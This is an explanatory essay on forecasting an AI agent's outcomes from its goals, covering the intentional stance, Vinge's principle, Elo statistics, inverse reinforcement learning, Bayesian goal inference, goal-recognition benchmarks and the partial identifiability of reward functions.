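# Predicting an AI agent's outcomes from its goals without predicting its actions

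## How can an outcome be predictable when the actions are not?

Outcome-level prediction means forecasting the kind of result an agent will bring about without forecasting the steps it will take, which would be action-level prediction. For example, someone who hires a plumber expects the leak to stop without predicting which tool the plumber will use first. The distinction matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because capable systems often do things their developers did not foresee. Developers who knew such a system's goals might still be able to predict the outcome. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general account of prediction from attributed goals in *True Believers* (1981), and writers on AI safety later applied similar reasoning to machines that outperform people.

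### The airport and the chess game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described two such predictions in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In the first, a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, but can predict before getting into the car that the drive will end at the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and made entirely different turns. The prediction covers arrival in time for the flight, but not the route, the speed or the condition of the car at the end.

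The second case is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and "Mr. G", a considerably weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to guess either player's next move, he would name the move that looked best to him, so in any given position his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his forecast of any single move, but it does change his forecast of how the game will end. He puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov and less on draws and losses. There are a vast number of winning positions, but they are defined clearly enough that a game could refute the forecast. He doesn't predict how Kasparov will win, or claim that a win is certain.

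A chess opponent tries to stop Kasparov from winning, whereas nobody on the road to the airport is trying to stop the car from getting there. The forecast for Kasparov therefore depends on who he is playing. He also wanted to beat Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but he lost a match to it.

### The argument as four premises

An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions in response, such as a driver, a chess program, or a language model operating a computer. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, it uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations or actions, and researchers use one to represent what an agent is trying to achieve. The driver's reward function could give 1 for reaching the airport before the gate closes and 0 for anything else. An agent's world model is its representation of how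 its actions affect the world, such as the driver's knowledge of which streets run one way. Competence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a given environment.

With those in hand, the airport argument runs as follows.

1. The agent has goal G.
2. The agent is competent at pursuing G in this environment.
3. The agent's world model is accurate enough for the task.
4. G is reachable, meaning that at least one course of action open to the agent leads to it.

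Therefore the result will lie in the region of outcomes that G favours.

Yudkowsky states the first three premises for the driver. The friend wants the visitor to make the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows enough about the city. Yudkowsky points out that the visitor need not know any of the streets, or anything the friend knows about them, only that the friend's knowledge fits the city. The visitor does not even need to know where the drive begins. Yudkowsky leaves the fourth premise tacit, but the prediction also depends on it. If the only bridge to the airport has collapsed, a willing and skilful driver with a perfect map will still not arrive.

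The argument gives only a probability. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about an 81 per cent chance. The conclusion also covers only the features of the end state that G concerns. For example, a driver who cares only about the passenger catching a flight may well arrive with a scraped car door.

The friend's competence makes arrival predictable if the friend wants the visitor to catch the plane, but it makes a missed flight predictable if the friend secretly wants the visitor to stay another week. Greater skill therefore makes a forecast more reliable if it assumes the right goal, and more badly wrong if it doesn't. This matters a great deal for AI systems, because developers can measure much of a system's competence by setting it tasks but usually have to infer its goal from what it does.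 It hardly matters in rated chess, where almost everyone is trying to win.

The argument is therefore relevant to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer could establish that a system has a harmless goal, the four premises might support part of a safety case, even for situations where nobody can list what the system will do.

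### Many routes, one destination

The destination is easier to predict than the route, partly because so many routes lead to the same destination. Suppose the airport is ten blocks east and ten blocks north of the friend's house on a square grid. There are 184,756 shortest routes between them, so a passenger who guesses one at random has a 1 in 184,756 chance of naming the one the friend takes. All of them end at the airport, so the passenger doesn't need to know the route to predict where the car will stop.

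The passenger is confident of reaching the airport because the friend chooses turns by where they lead. The number of possible routes would not justify this confidence by itself. A driver who tossed a coin at every corner, going east on heads and north on tails, would be at the airport after twenty blocks only about 18 per cent of the time.

Dennett makes a similar point with a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Indefinitely many finger movements and vocal vibrations would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, so a forecaster who tracks the order can ignore those differences. Dennett concedes that nobody can predict a trader's exact purchases, or the exact words of a politician's speech, by thinking about what the person wants. But less specific forecasts can be very reliable, such as that the trader will not buy utility shares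 that day, or that the politician will side with the unions against the party.

### Errors that the agent corrects

The second reason outcomes are predictable is that an agent can correct its mistakes. A driver who takes a wrong turn notices and finds another way to the destination.

Alex Flint generalised this behaviour in *The ground of optimization*. He calls a physical system an optimising system if it tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The broad set is the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. One of his examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and reasons to follow it. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders change what they do the next day but still complete the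 house. Another example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer, whereas most software doesn't recover this way when a variable is overwritten.

Correction can keep an agent on course most of the time even if it sometimes strays. Suppose an agent on course strays with probability 0.01 at each step, and an agent off course gets back with probability 0.5. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If x is the share of time on course, then 0.01x = 0.5(1 − x), which gives x = 0.5/0.51, or about 98 per cent. This long-run share does not depend on the length of the journey. Over 100 steps the agent strays about once and spends about two steps recovering, so the driver loses a couple of blocks.

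If straying becomes irreversible and nothing else changes, the agent still has a 1 per cent chance of straying at each step, but it can no longer recover. The chance that it has never strayed after n steps is 0.99 to the power n, which is about 37 per cent after 100 steps and below 1 per cent after 500.

Mixed cases are probably more realistic. If one mistake in a hundred is irreversible and the agent can recover from the rest, it gets through 100 steps without disaster about 99 per cent of the time, and through 10,000 steps less than 40 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the chances stay the same at every step, which would not be true for a driver heading into a snowstorm. Still, they suggest that when forecasting the outcome of a long run of actions, the rate of mistakes matters less than the share that the agent cannot undo.

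Flint stresses that every basin has an edge. If the contents of the builders' chamber are scrambled thoroughly enough, no builders are left to repair anything. Chess roughly illustrates such an edge, because a strong player can give its opponent a head start by playing without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports how the open-source engine Leela did against humans with this handicap. When Leela started without a rook, it gradually reduced the disadvantage until one serious error by the human made the game close, and then it usually won as the human made further small errors. Without two knights it won one game, drew three and lost one, and one of the draws was due to a computer crash. Five games are too few to locate the edge accurately, but starting without a rook seems to leave Leela inside the basin against most of these opponents,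 and starting without two knights seems to put it near the edge.

### Skill differences without known moves

Chess ratings offer the cleanest evidence that skill alone can support a forecast of results. In the Elo system, which most chess organisations use in some form, each player has a rating, and the expected score of a player who is D points ahead of the opponent is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

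A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. At a gap of 400 points the formula gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or 0.91, and at 800 points it gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws, so it is not the same as a 91 per cent chance of winning. The formula's only input is the difference between the two ratings, so it uses no information about openings, positions or moves.

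The official table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, differs slightly from the formula, giving 0.92 at 400 points and 1.0 for any gap above 735. The statistician Jeff Sonas checked such forecasts against 1.54 million rated games from 2007 to 2010 and found that favourites did somewhat worse than their ratings implied (*The Elo rating system*, 2011). In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2 per cent. Sonas found that shrinking every gap by one sixth made the formula fit the results, and the corrected formula gives 0.87 at 400 points. Players 700 to 900 points ahead scored between 98 and 100 per cent. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) described how Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won all 11 of his games against opponents rated no higher than 2250. FIDE changed its rules so that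 top players could no longer gain rating points that way.

Elo ratings measure how good players are at achieving the goal set by the rules of the contest. Forecasts based on these ratings therefore depend on both players wanting to win, which the formula does not account for. A grandmaster bribed to lose still has the same rating, but the forecast for that game is worthless.

A forecaster can also predict results from a track record without attributing any goal. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research field around forecasts of this sort. It argues that anticipating every step of an AI system is impractical and perhaps undesirable, since people want outputs that they could not have produced themselves. In one of its examples, six hypothetical self-driving systems have the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. A forecaster can predict quite well which trips one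 of them will complete successfully by using a simple function of how winding the road is, without any view about what the car is for. No simple function seems to work for two of the others. This method needs past trips that resemble the next one, whereas attributing a goal might allow forecasts in situations where there is no record to consult.

### Vinge's principle

Predicting outcomes is more than a convenience if people cannot always predict a capable agent's actions, however hard they try. A simple argument that they cannot is that an author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the comment that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

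*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, generalizes the observation. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. So programmers who build a machine that plays better than they do cannot foresee its exact moves by their own reasoning. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents as an impossibility proof the related claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system (2019). Neither claim rules out predicting outcomes.

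A reader of the Arbital entry objected that one could in principle predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper. That is true, but the entry limits its claim to prediction without machine aid, and someone who executes the program by hand is doing the same computation as the machine, only much more slowly. The principle concerns what a predictor can do with their own skill in the time available, which is usually what matters in a chess game. It also doesn't apply where the best play is simple enough for everyone to know. In noughts and crosses, for example, no program can surprise a careful adult with a move that is better than the known ones.

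Under this principle, a capable agent's actions can still be partly predictable. Dennett observes that a typical chess position offers many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, so thinking about what the opponent wants narrows the options considerably even when it cannot identify a single move. Sometimes one move is clearly the least bad, and then even a weak player can predict it.

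Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer who comes to think more highly of a chess program grows less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. A thought experiment shows that confidence about the outcome does not have to be built from confidence about the moves.

An observer playing chess against Deep Blue can assign a probability to each of its possible moves at every turn. This need not take any skill, since giving each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance is a well-calibrated forecast. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to these probabilities. The observer's forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and not to RandomBlue.

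The observer should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. When Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue must have rated that move above the one that looked best to the observer. When RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, it has probably picked a bad one at random, which improves the observer's prospects, so unpredictability alone is not a sign of skill.

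Arbital attributes the difference between the two forecasts to the observer's limited ability to work out consequences. An observer with unlimited computing power would know each of Deep Blue's moves and assign it probability 1, so RandomBlue would play the same moves as Deep Blue. For any other observer, the belief that Deep Blue chooses moves because they tend to win contains information that the move probabilities lack. An outcome forecast for a superior agent depends on this belief about how the agent chooses, so the forecast may be wrong if the belief is false.

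### The intentional stance

Dennett argues that such a belief, even about a machine, is justified if it predicts well. In *True Believers* he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a forecaster applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, the forecaster ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the forecaster treats the thing as a rational agent. The forecaster works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its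 goals.

To show what the third stance can do, Dennett imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. As in the airport example, this forecast relies on what people want and doesn't require predicting each action. The Martian reaches the same forecast, but only by tracking a huge number of interactions, including the braking that averted a collision at an intersection five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to someone who had never thought of people as wanting things. Dennett concludes that a Martian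 who saw only particles would miss a real pattern, one that persists through many changes in the physical details.

Predicting behaviour from goals can look too easy, an objection Dennett raises against himself with the lectern in his lecture room. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we predict its behaviour perfectly. Dennett replies that this attribution adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and some computers, he argues, attributing beliefs and desires yields forecasts that no other practical method can deliver. This seems right, and it supplies a usable standard, which is that a goal attribution must let the forecaster predict something they did not already know when choosing the goal.

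Dennett concludes that any system the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, or, as he put it in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), an intentional system "whatever its innards". Many people who apply the stance to AI claim less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats it as a pragmatic strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. This weaker reading is enough for forecasting. Here, a goal attribution is the claim that a system pursues a given goal. People make the claim because it explains or predicts what the system does, and they can make it without deciding whether the system has a mind.

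Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied the standard in an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, how to act on suspicions about a player in the party game Werewolf, and which way the result of a social-science experiment would go. For each case they collected 16 outputs, some probability judgements and some decisions. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16.

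The lectern problem also has a mathematical form. If the number can be linked to the answers in any way, one number can encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that the chance of choosing an action only rise or only fall as the belief grew stronger. Under that restriction, beliefs inferred from the probability judgements predicted the decisions, and vice versa. For highly capable models, the forecasts ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and they remained accurate for types of instruction and subject areas that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable.

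This is good evidence that the stance can be useful with some AI systems, but it concerns beliefs more than goals. Many of the instructions told the models what to aim at, for instance by specifying how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, so the researchers did not have to discover it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance often helpful with language models, but notes that a change of context easily alters their beliefs, and that they readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Both are reasons for more care than with a person like Mrs Gardner's husband, who would still want dinner if someone rephrased the question.

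### Systems that settle without a goal

Many outcomes are predictable even when no goal is involved. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that turns over once a minute. If it shows heads now, it will show heads in a hundred minutes, and we can know this without imagining each step. But the same rule also lets us predict every face in between, whereas the passenger, knowing the driver, can predict the destination but none of the turns.

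A ball in a valley is more like the driver. It ends at the bottom wherever it starts on the slopes, even if someone nudges it on the way down. Flint counts the ball and valley as a weak optimising system. He excludes a satellite, because after a push it stays in its new orbit instead of tending to return to the old one. He also excludes balls bouncing around a billiard table, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Gravity, friction and the shape of the ground determine where the ball in the valley rests, so saying that it also wants to be low would be treating it like Dennett's lectern. A tendency to return after a disturbance therefore does not by itself show that a system has a goal.

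A barrier across the slope stops the ball. But a sufficiently capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom will get it past the barrier, and an observer can predict this without knowing whether the robot will lift the ball, push it round or knock the barrier down. The observer can make the same forecast about obstacles that nobody has thought of yet. Matching that forecast from the physical stance would require describing every obstacle and simulating the robot's response to each. Flint treats the difference between the ball and the robot as a matter of degree, with the robot's system surviving a wider range of disturbances. The exact boundary is unsettled, and *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of its own agenda, lists an exact definition of optimization among the problems the group is still trying to solve.

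The robot also makes the outcome easier to change. In the bare valley, a microscopic change to the ball or the ground generally won't make the ball roll to a different place. But Flint points out that flipping the sign on some critical computations in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, while leaving it just as capable. He calls this property retargetability. An observer who knew everything about the valley and the robot's skill would then predict the opposite of what happens. Without reading the code, the observer could tell the altered robot from the original only by watching what it does.

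## How is a goal inferred from behaviour?

An observer can infer an agent's goal by asking which goals would have led a competent planner to do what the agent did. This is the reverse of planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do. In machine learning it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL looks for a reward function that explains the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to find a policy that scores well on a given reward function.

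### Solving for the reward

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer works from a record of what the agent did in a variety of circumstances, a record of what it sensed, and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

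They treat the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the driver on the way to the airport, the states could be street corners and the actions could be turns. The observer knows all of this and, in the simplest case, the agent's whole policy too, but doesn't know the reward R(s) of each state s.

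To test a candidate reward function, the observer computes Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the agent would collect by taking action a in state s and following its usual policy from then on. If the agent chooses perfectly, its actual choice must be at least as good as any alternative:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a,

where π(s) is the action that the policy picks in state s. Each Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so these are linear inequalities. Any reward function that satisfies them all explains the behaviour.

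Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell observed that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every policy then has a value of zero and none is better than the observed one. A driver who cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer one turn to another, so no route could count as evidence against this explanation. Because it fits every policy, it predicts nothing, which is the fault Dennett warned about with his lectern example.

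Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for reward functions under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds such a function efficiently. The preference rules out the zero reward, but it is a convention for choosing one answer. The observed behaviour is not evidence that the agent's real reward function separates good actions from bad ones so sharply.

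The inequalities also don't allow for mistakes. If the driver misses the turning for the airport and has to double back, the observer must either find rewards that make the detour worthwhile or settle for rewards, such as zero everywhere, that make every route equally good.

### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the agent usually chooses well, but not always. Their agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probability

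P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Z.

Here Q* is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. α represents how reliably the agent picks good actions. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. If one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other, an agent with α = 1 picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, and an agent with α = 0.1 picks it 55 per cent.

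The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed choice:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

A missed turning now makes the airport hypothesis slightly less probable but doesn't refute it. The zero reward also loses its advantage, because it makes every action equally likely. Suppose the agent faces those two actions ten times and always picks the same one. With α = 1, a reward function that makes this action better by 2 gives the sequence a probability of about 0.28. The zero reward gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, about 288 times lower.

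The result is a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir think this is the right kind of answer because the behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its next move leads at random to one of three states, including the one it is already in. The agent may value that state itself, or it may go there because it often leads to one of the other two. They caution that such distributions tend to have several peaks, so the single most probable reward function can be a poor summary.

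The estimate also depends on the prior. For an environment that looks like a planning problem, they suggest a prior under which most states probably have low rewards and a few have high ones. They proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable answer under one particular prior, when the agent is perfect and the observer knows its whole policy. The older method's convention was therefore equivalent to an assumption about which rewards are likely. They also simulated two imperfect agents, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For these agents, the Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than the older algorithm's.

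Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential form to whole routes instead of single choices. They describe each route by a list of features f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give each feature a weight in the list θ. The reward of a route is the weighted sum θ·f, and its probability is

P(route | θ) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ).

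Many different distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the routes that drivers took. This formula was chosen because it gives the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further preference among routes. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's predicted routes have the same average features as the real ones. Setting every weight to zero generally doesn't produce this match, because it makes absurd detours as probable as direct routes.

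The two models can give different probabilities even when all routes are equally good. Suppose three routes lead from one town to another, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. A model of single choices splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each.

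Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 other trips. The model predicted each route from its start and end. On average, its most probable route matched 79 per cent of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 77 per cent for the model of single choices and 72 per cent for a rule that predicted the fastest route. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing the destination and assuming that drivers take the fastest route. Learning their preferences about roads and turns added about six percentage points.

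### From rewards to goals

In many situations the observer doesn't need to consider every possible reward function, only which of several places or objects the agent is trying to reach. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed this version to explain how people understand each other, and presented it as a precise form of Dennett's intentional stance. The observer combines a prior over goals with a model of planning:

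P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

In the model, agents move around simple mazes. An agent incurs a penalty for each step, proportional to the step's length, and a penalty for standing still, until it reaches its goal. A rational agent therefore takes the shortest path, but the model allows for some deviation.

In three experiments, people watched animations of such agents and either judged the agent's goal, during or after the movement, or predicted where it would go next. Baker and colleagues found that inverse planning could account for these judgements quantitatively. This is evidence about how people attribute goals, but it doesn't show how often they are right. The habit seems to start early. Earlier studies they cite found that infants of six to twelve months expect a moving shape to keep heading efficiently for the same goal after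 its surroundings change.

### A walk along a line

A small example shows what this method can establish and what it can leave open. An agent stands on a line. Place A is some way to its left, place B is more than three steps to its right, and place C is beyond B. The observer knows that the agent is heading for one of them and initially considers each equally likely. The agent is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, and each step has a reward of −1.

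A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the agent's path, the step itself and the one that undoes it. The values of stepping right and stepping left therefore differ by 2. If the agent wants B, it steps right with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. If it wants A, it steps right with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The ratio of these probabilities is e², so each step to the right multiplies the odds that the agent wants B rather than A by about 7.4. Three steps multiply them by e⁶, or about 403.

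An agent that wants C also steps right with probability 0.88, however, so the odds of B against C remain at one to one.

| Steps right | Odds of B over A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The observer is now almost certain that the agent is heading right, but has learned nothing about whether it is going to B or C, because an agent going to either place behaves the same way until it reaches B. Stopping at B would be evidence that B is the destination. Once the agent has passed B, each further step right multiplies the odds of C over B by e².

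Until then, any judgement about whether B or C is more likely comes from the prior. An observer who initially thought C nine times as likely as B would still think so after three steps, or after thirty if B were that far away. Ziebart and colleagues show the same effect on a map of Pittsburgh with five possible destinations. A partly completed drive west makes the three eastern destinations very improbable, and the relative probability of the other two then depends mainly on how likely each was beforehand.

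How much this matters depends on the forecast. Three steps are enough to predict whether the agent will end up to the right of where it started, but they don't help predict whether it will stop at B.

### What the observer has to supply

Even the 403 to 1 depends on things the observer did not learn from the walk, including the list of candidate goals. The calculation divides all the probability among A, B and C, so if the agent is out for exercise and will turn round after four steps, the observer will still be 99.9 per cent sure that it is going to B or C. Baker and colleagues open their paper with a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. An observer can consider these explanations only if the list includes goals that change and goals with several stages, so Baker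 and colleagues built models with each.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of the situation and writes a program that specifies the possible goals, the costs and what the agent can see. A separate algorithm then does the inverse planning. The results matched human judgements better than those of larger models that answered directly. This method removes much of the manual work, but it still can't infer a goal that the language model left out.

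In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict behaviour without listing possible goals. They point out that we can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where the pedestrian is going. In their method, a language model writes short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, and Bayesian inference weighs them. They report up to 50 per cent higher accuracy than rival methods. But they tested predictions of the agent's next action or next few actions rather than outcomes, and a program that reproduces someone's routine may not show what they would do if the routine stopped working.

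The observer also needs a model of the agent's errors. With α = 0.1 in place of 1, the same three steps give odds of only 1.8 to 1 for B over A, and with α = 3 they give about 66 million to 1. The odds also depend on the form of the model. Suppose the observer uses Ziebart and colleagues' formula for whole routes, on a line that extends without limit in both directions. Let r be the total weight of all walks that end one step closer to the goal. Such a walk either gets there in one step, with weight 1/e, or first steps away from the goal and then has to make up two steps, with weight r²/e. So r = (1 + r²)/e, which gives r ≈ 0.44. Each step right multiplies the odds of B over A by 1/r², or about 5.2, so three steps give 140 to 1 instead of 403 to 1. B and C remain tied under both formulas.

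Both formulas treat mistakes as random variation around good plans, which does not describe people well. Someone who has forgotten that a door is locked will walk all the way to it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) instead models an agent that searches for a plan within a limited time, acts on whatever partial plan it has found, and then searches again. In the paper's test game, a player must collect keys and open doors to reach one of several gems. An observer with this model can recognise a walk into a dead end as a poor plan for getting a particular gem, rather than as strong evidence that the player wanted a different one.

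Finally, the observer has to know what the agent believes. Baker and colleagues assume that their agents see the whole maze, so their beliefs always match their surroundings. If the agent on the line wants A but has its map upside down, it will walk right, and the observer will conclude, with odds of 403 to 1, that the agent prefers B. The more reliable the observer thinks the agent is, the more confident the observer will be in this mistaken conclusion.

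### Goal recognition in 2026

Recent work uses much more powerful tools but keeps most of these assumptions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could infer an agent's goal themselves. Each model received the rules of a small artificial world, its starting state, some of the agent's actions and a list of candidate goals that always included the right one. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and operating dock robots, and had about 14 candidate goals on average. The paper compared the models with a conventional algorithm that works out which actions every plan for a goal must include and counts how many of them have occurred.

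| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions visible | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

A recogniser could return several goals as equally likely, and its answer counted as correct if the right goal was among them. The 67 per cent for GPT-OSS therefore overstates how well it identified the goal, because with a tenth of the actions visible it returned about five goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the conventional algorithm. With every action visible, GPT-OSS usually returned one goal and was nearly always right.

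GPT-4o was no more accurate with all of the evidence than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on background knowledge and fails to take in new observations. This may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to give scores without first working through the evidence. GPT-OSS produced roughly seven to twelve times as much output per problem as GPT-4o, most of it presumably reasoning. Several errors also came from models assuming that the list of actions was complete, since the prompt didn't mention that it might have gaps. Some models treated a sequence with missing steps as impossible or mistook a half-finished tower of blocks for the final one.

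Stronger models now exist and may well do better. But these models had help that an observer of a real agent would not have, since the list contained the true goal and the agent was following a plan that achieved it.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) inferred agents' beliefs as well as their goals. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and could wrongly believe that up to five places were closed. They trained a neural network to infer a pedestrian's preferences, beliefs and destination from the current walk and earlier ones. They assume that the possible preferences and beliefs are fixed in advance, that each walk has a single destination, and that pedestrians follow nearly the shortest path.

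The benchmark was a Bayesian inverse planner with a Boltzmann model of the pedestrians' steps, which suited the simulation well. It identified the destination 35 per cent of the time halfway through a walk, 68 per cent of the time nine-tenths of the way through, and 93 per cent of the time at the end. The neural network was right 36 per cent of the time at the halfway point, but only 56 per cent of the time at the end. Always guessing the place that the pedestrian had visited most often was right 12 per cent of the time. So even a method with a nearly correct model of the agent usually picked the wrong destination halfway through a walk, like the observer who can't tell B from C.

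Beliefs were harder to recover than desires. When Doering and colleagues changed the network's estimate of a pedestrian's desires to favour a different type of place, its forecast shifted towards places of that type by an average of 34 percentage points. When they changed its estimate of the pedestrian's beliefs so that the pedestrian thought the true destination was closed, the forecast for that destination fell by only about two points. Removing the belief component barely changed how often the network predicted the right destination. The network learned from simulated pedestrians labelled with their true beliefs and desires, and Doering and colleagues note that records of real people's movements have no such labels.

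## What about a goal can behaviour never settle?

The observer who couldn't tell whether the agent on the line was heading for B or C could have found out by watching a little longer. Other questions about a goal can't be settled however long the observer watches, because two different goals would produce exactly the same behaviour. A goal is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible goal. Reward functions are usually only partially identifiable, meaning that unlimited data rules some out but leaves a family that fit equally well. This matters to a forecaster only if members of that family lead to different predictions.

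### Two diners

Ann and Ben eat at the same café every day. Each can order the dish of the day (action a) or a sandwich (action b). The dish of the day is equally likely to be fish (state 1) or stew (state 2). Ann values fish and stew at 1 each, while Ben values fish at 2 and stew at 0. Both value the sandwich at 0.8, and both prefer the dish of the day because it is worth 1 to them on average. If they are Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, they also make mistakes at the same rate, each ordering the sandwich 45 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only their orders will never learn that their tastes differ.

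Then the café stops selling fish. Ann still prefers the dish of the day, which is worth 1 to her as before. It is now worth 0 to Ben, so he switches to the sandwich.

Many other tastes fit the same record. A diner who values stew at x and fish at 2 − x also gets 1 on average from the dish of the day, but gets x when the café serves only stew. Since x can be any number, the old orders put no limit on what the dish will be worth after the change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If some actions have different consequences in a new environment, then whatever average reward we choose for those actions, some reward function gives them that reward and fits all the old behaviour.

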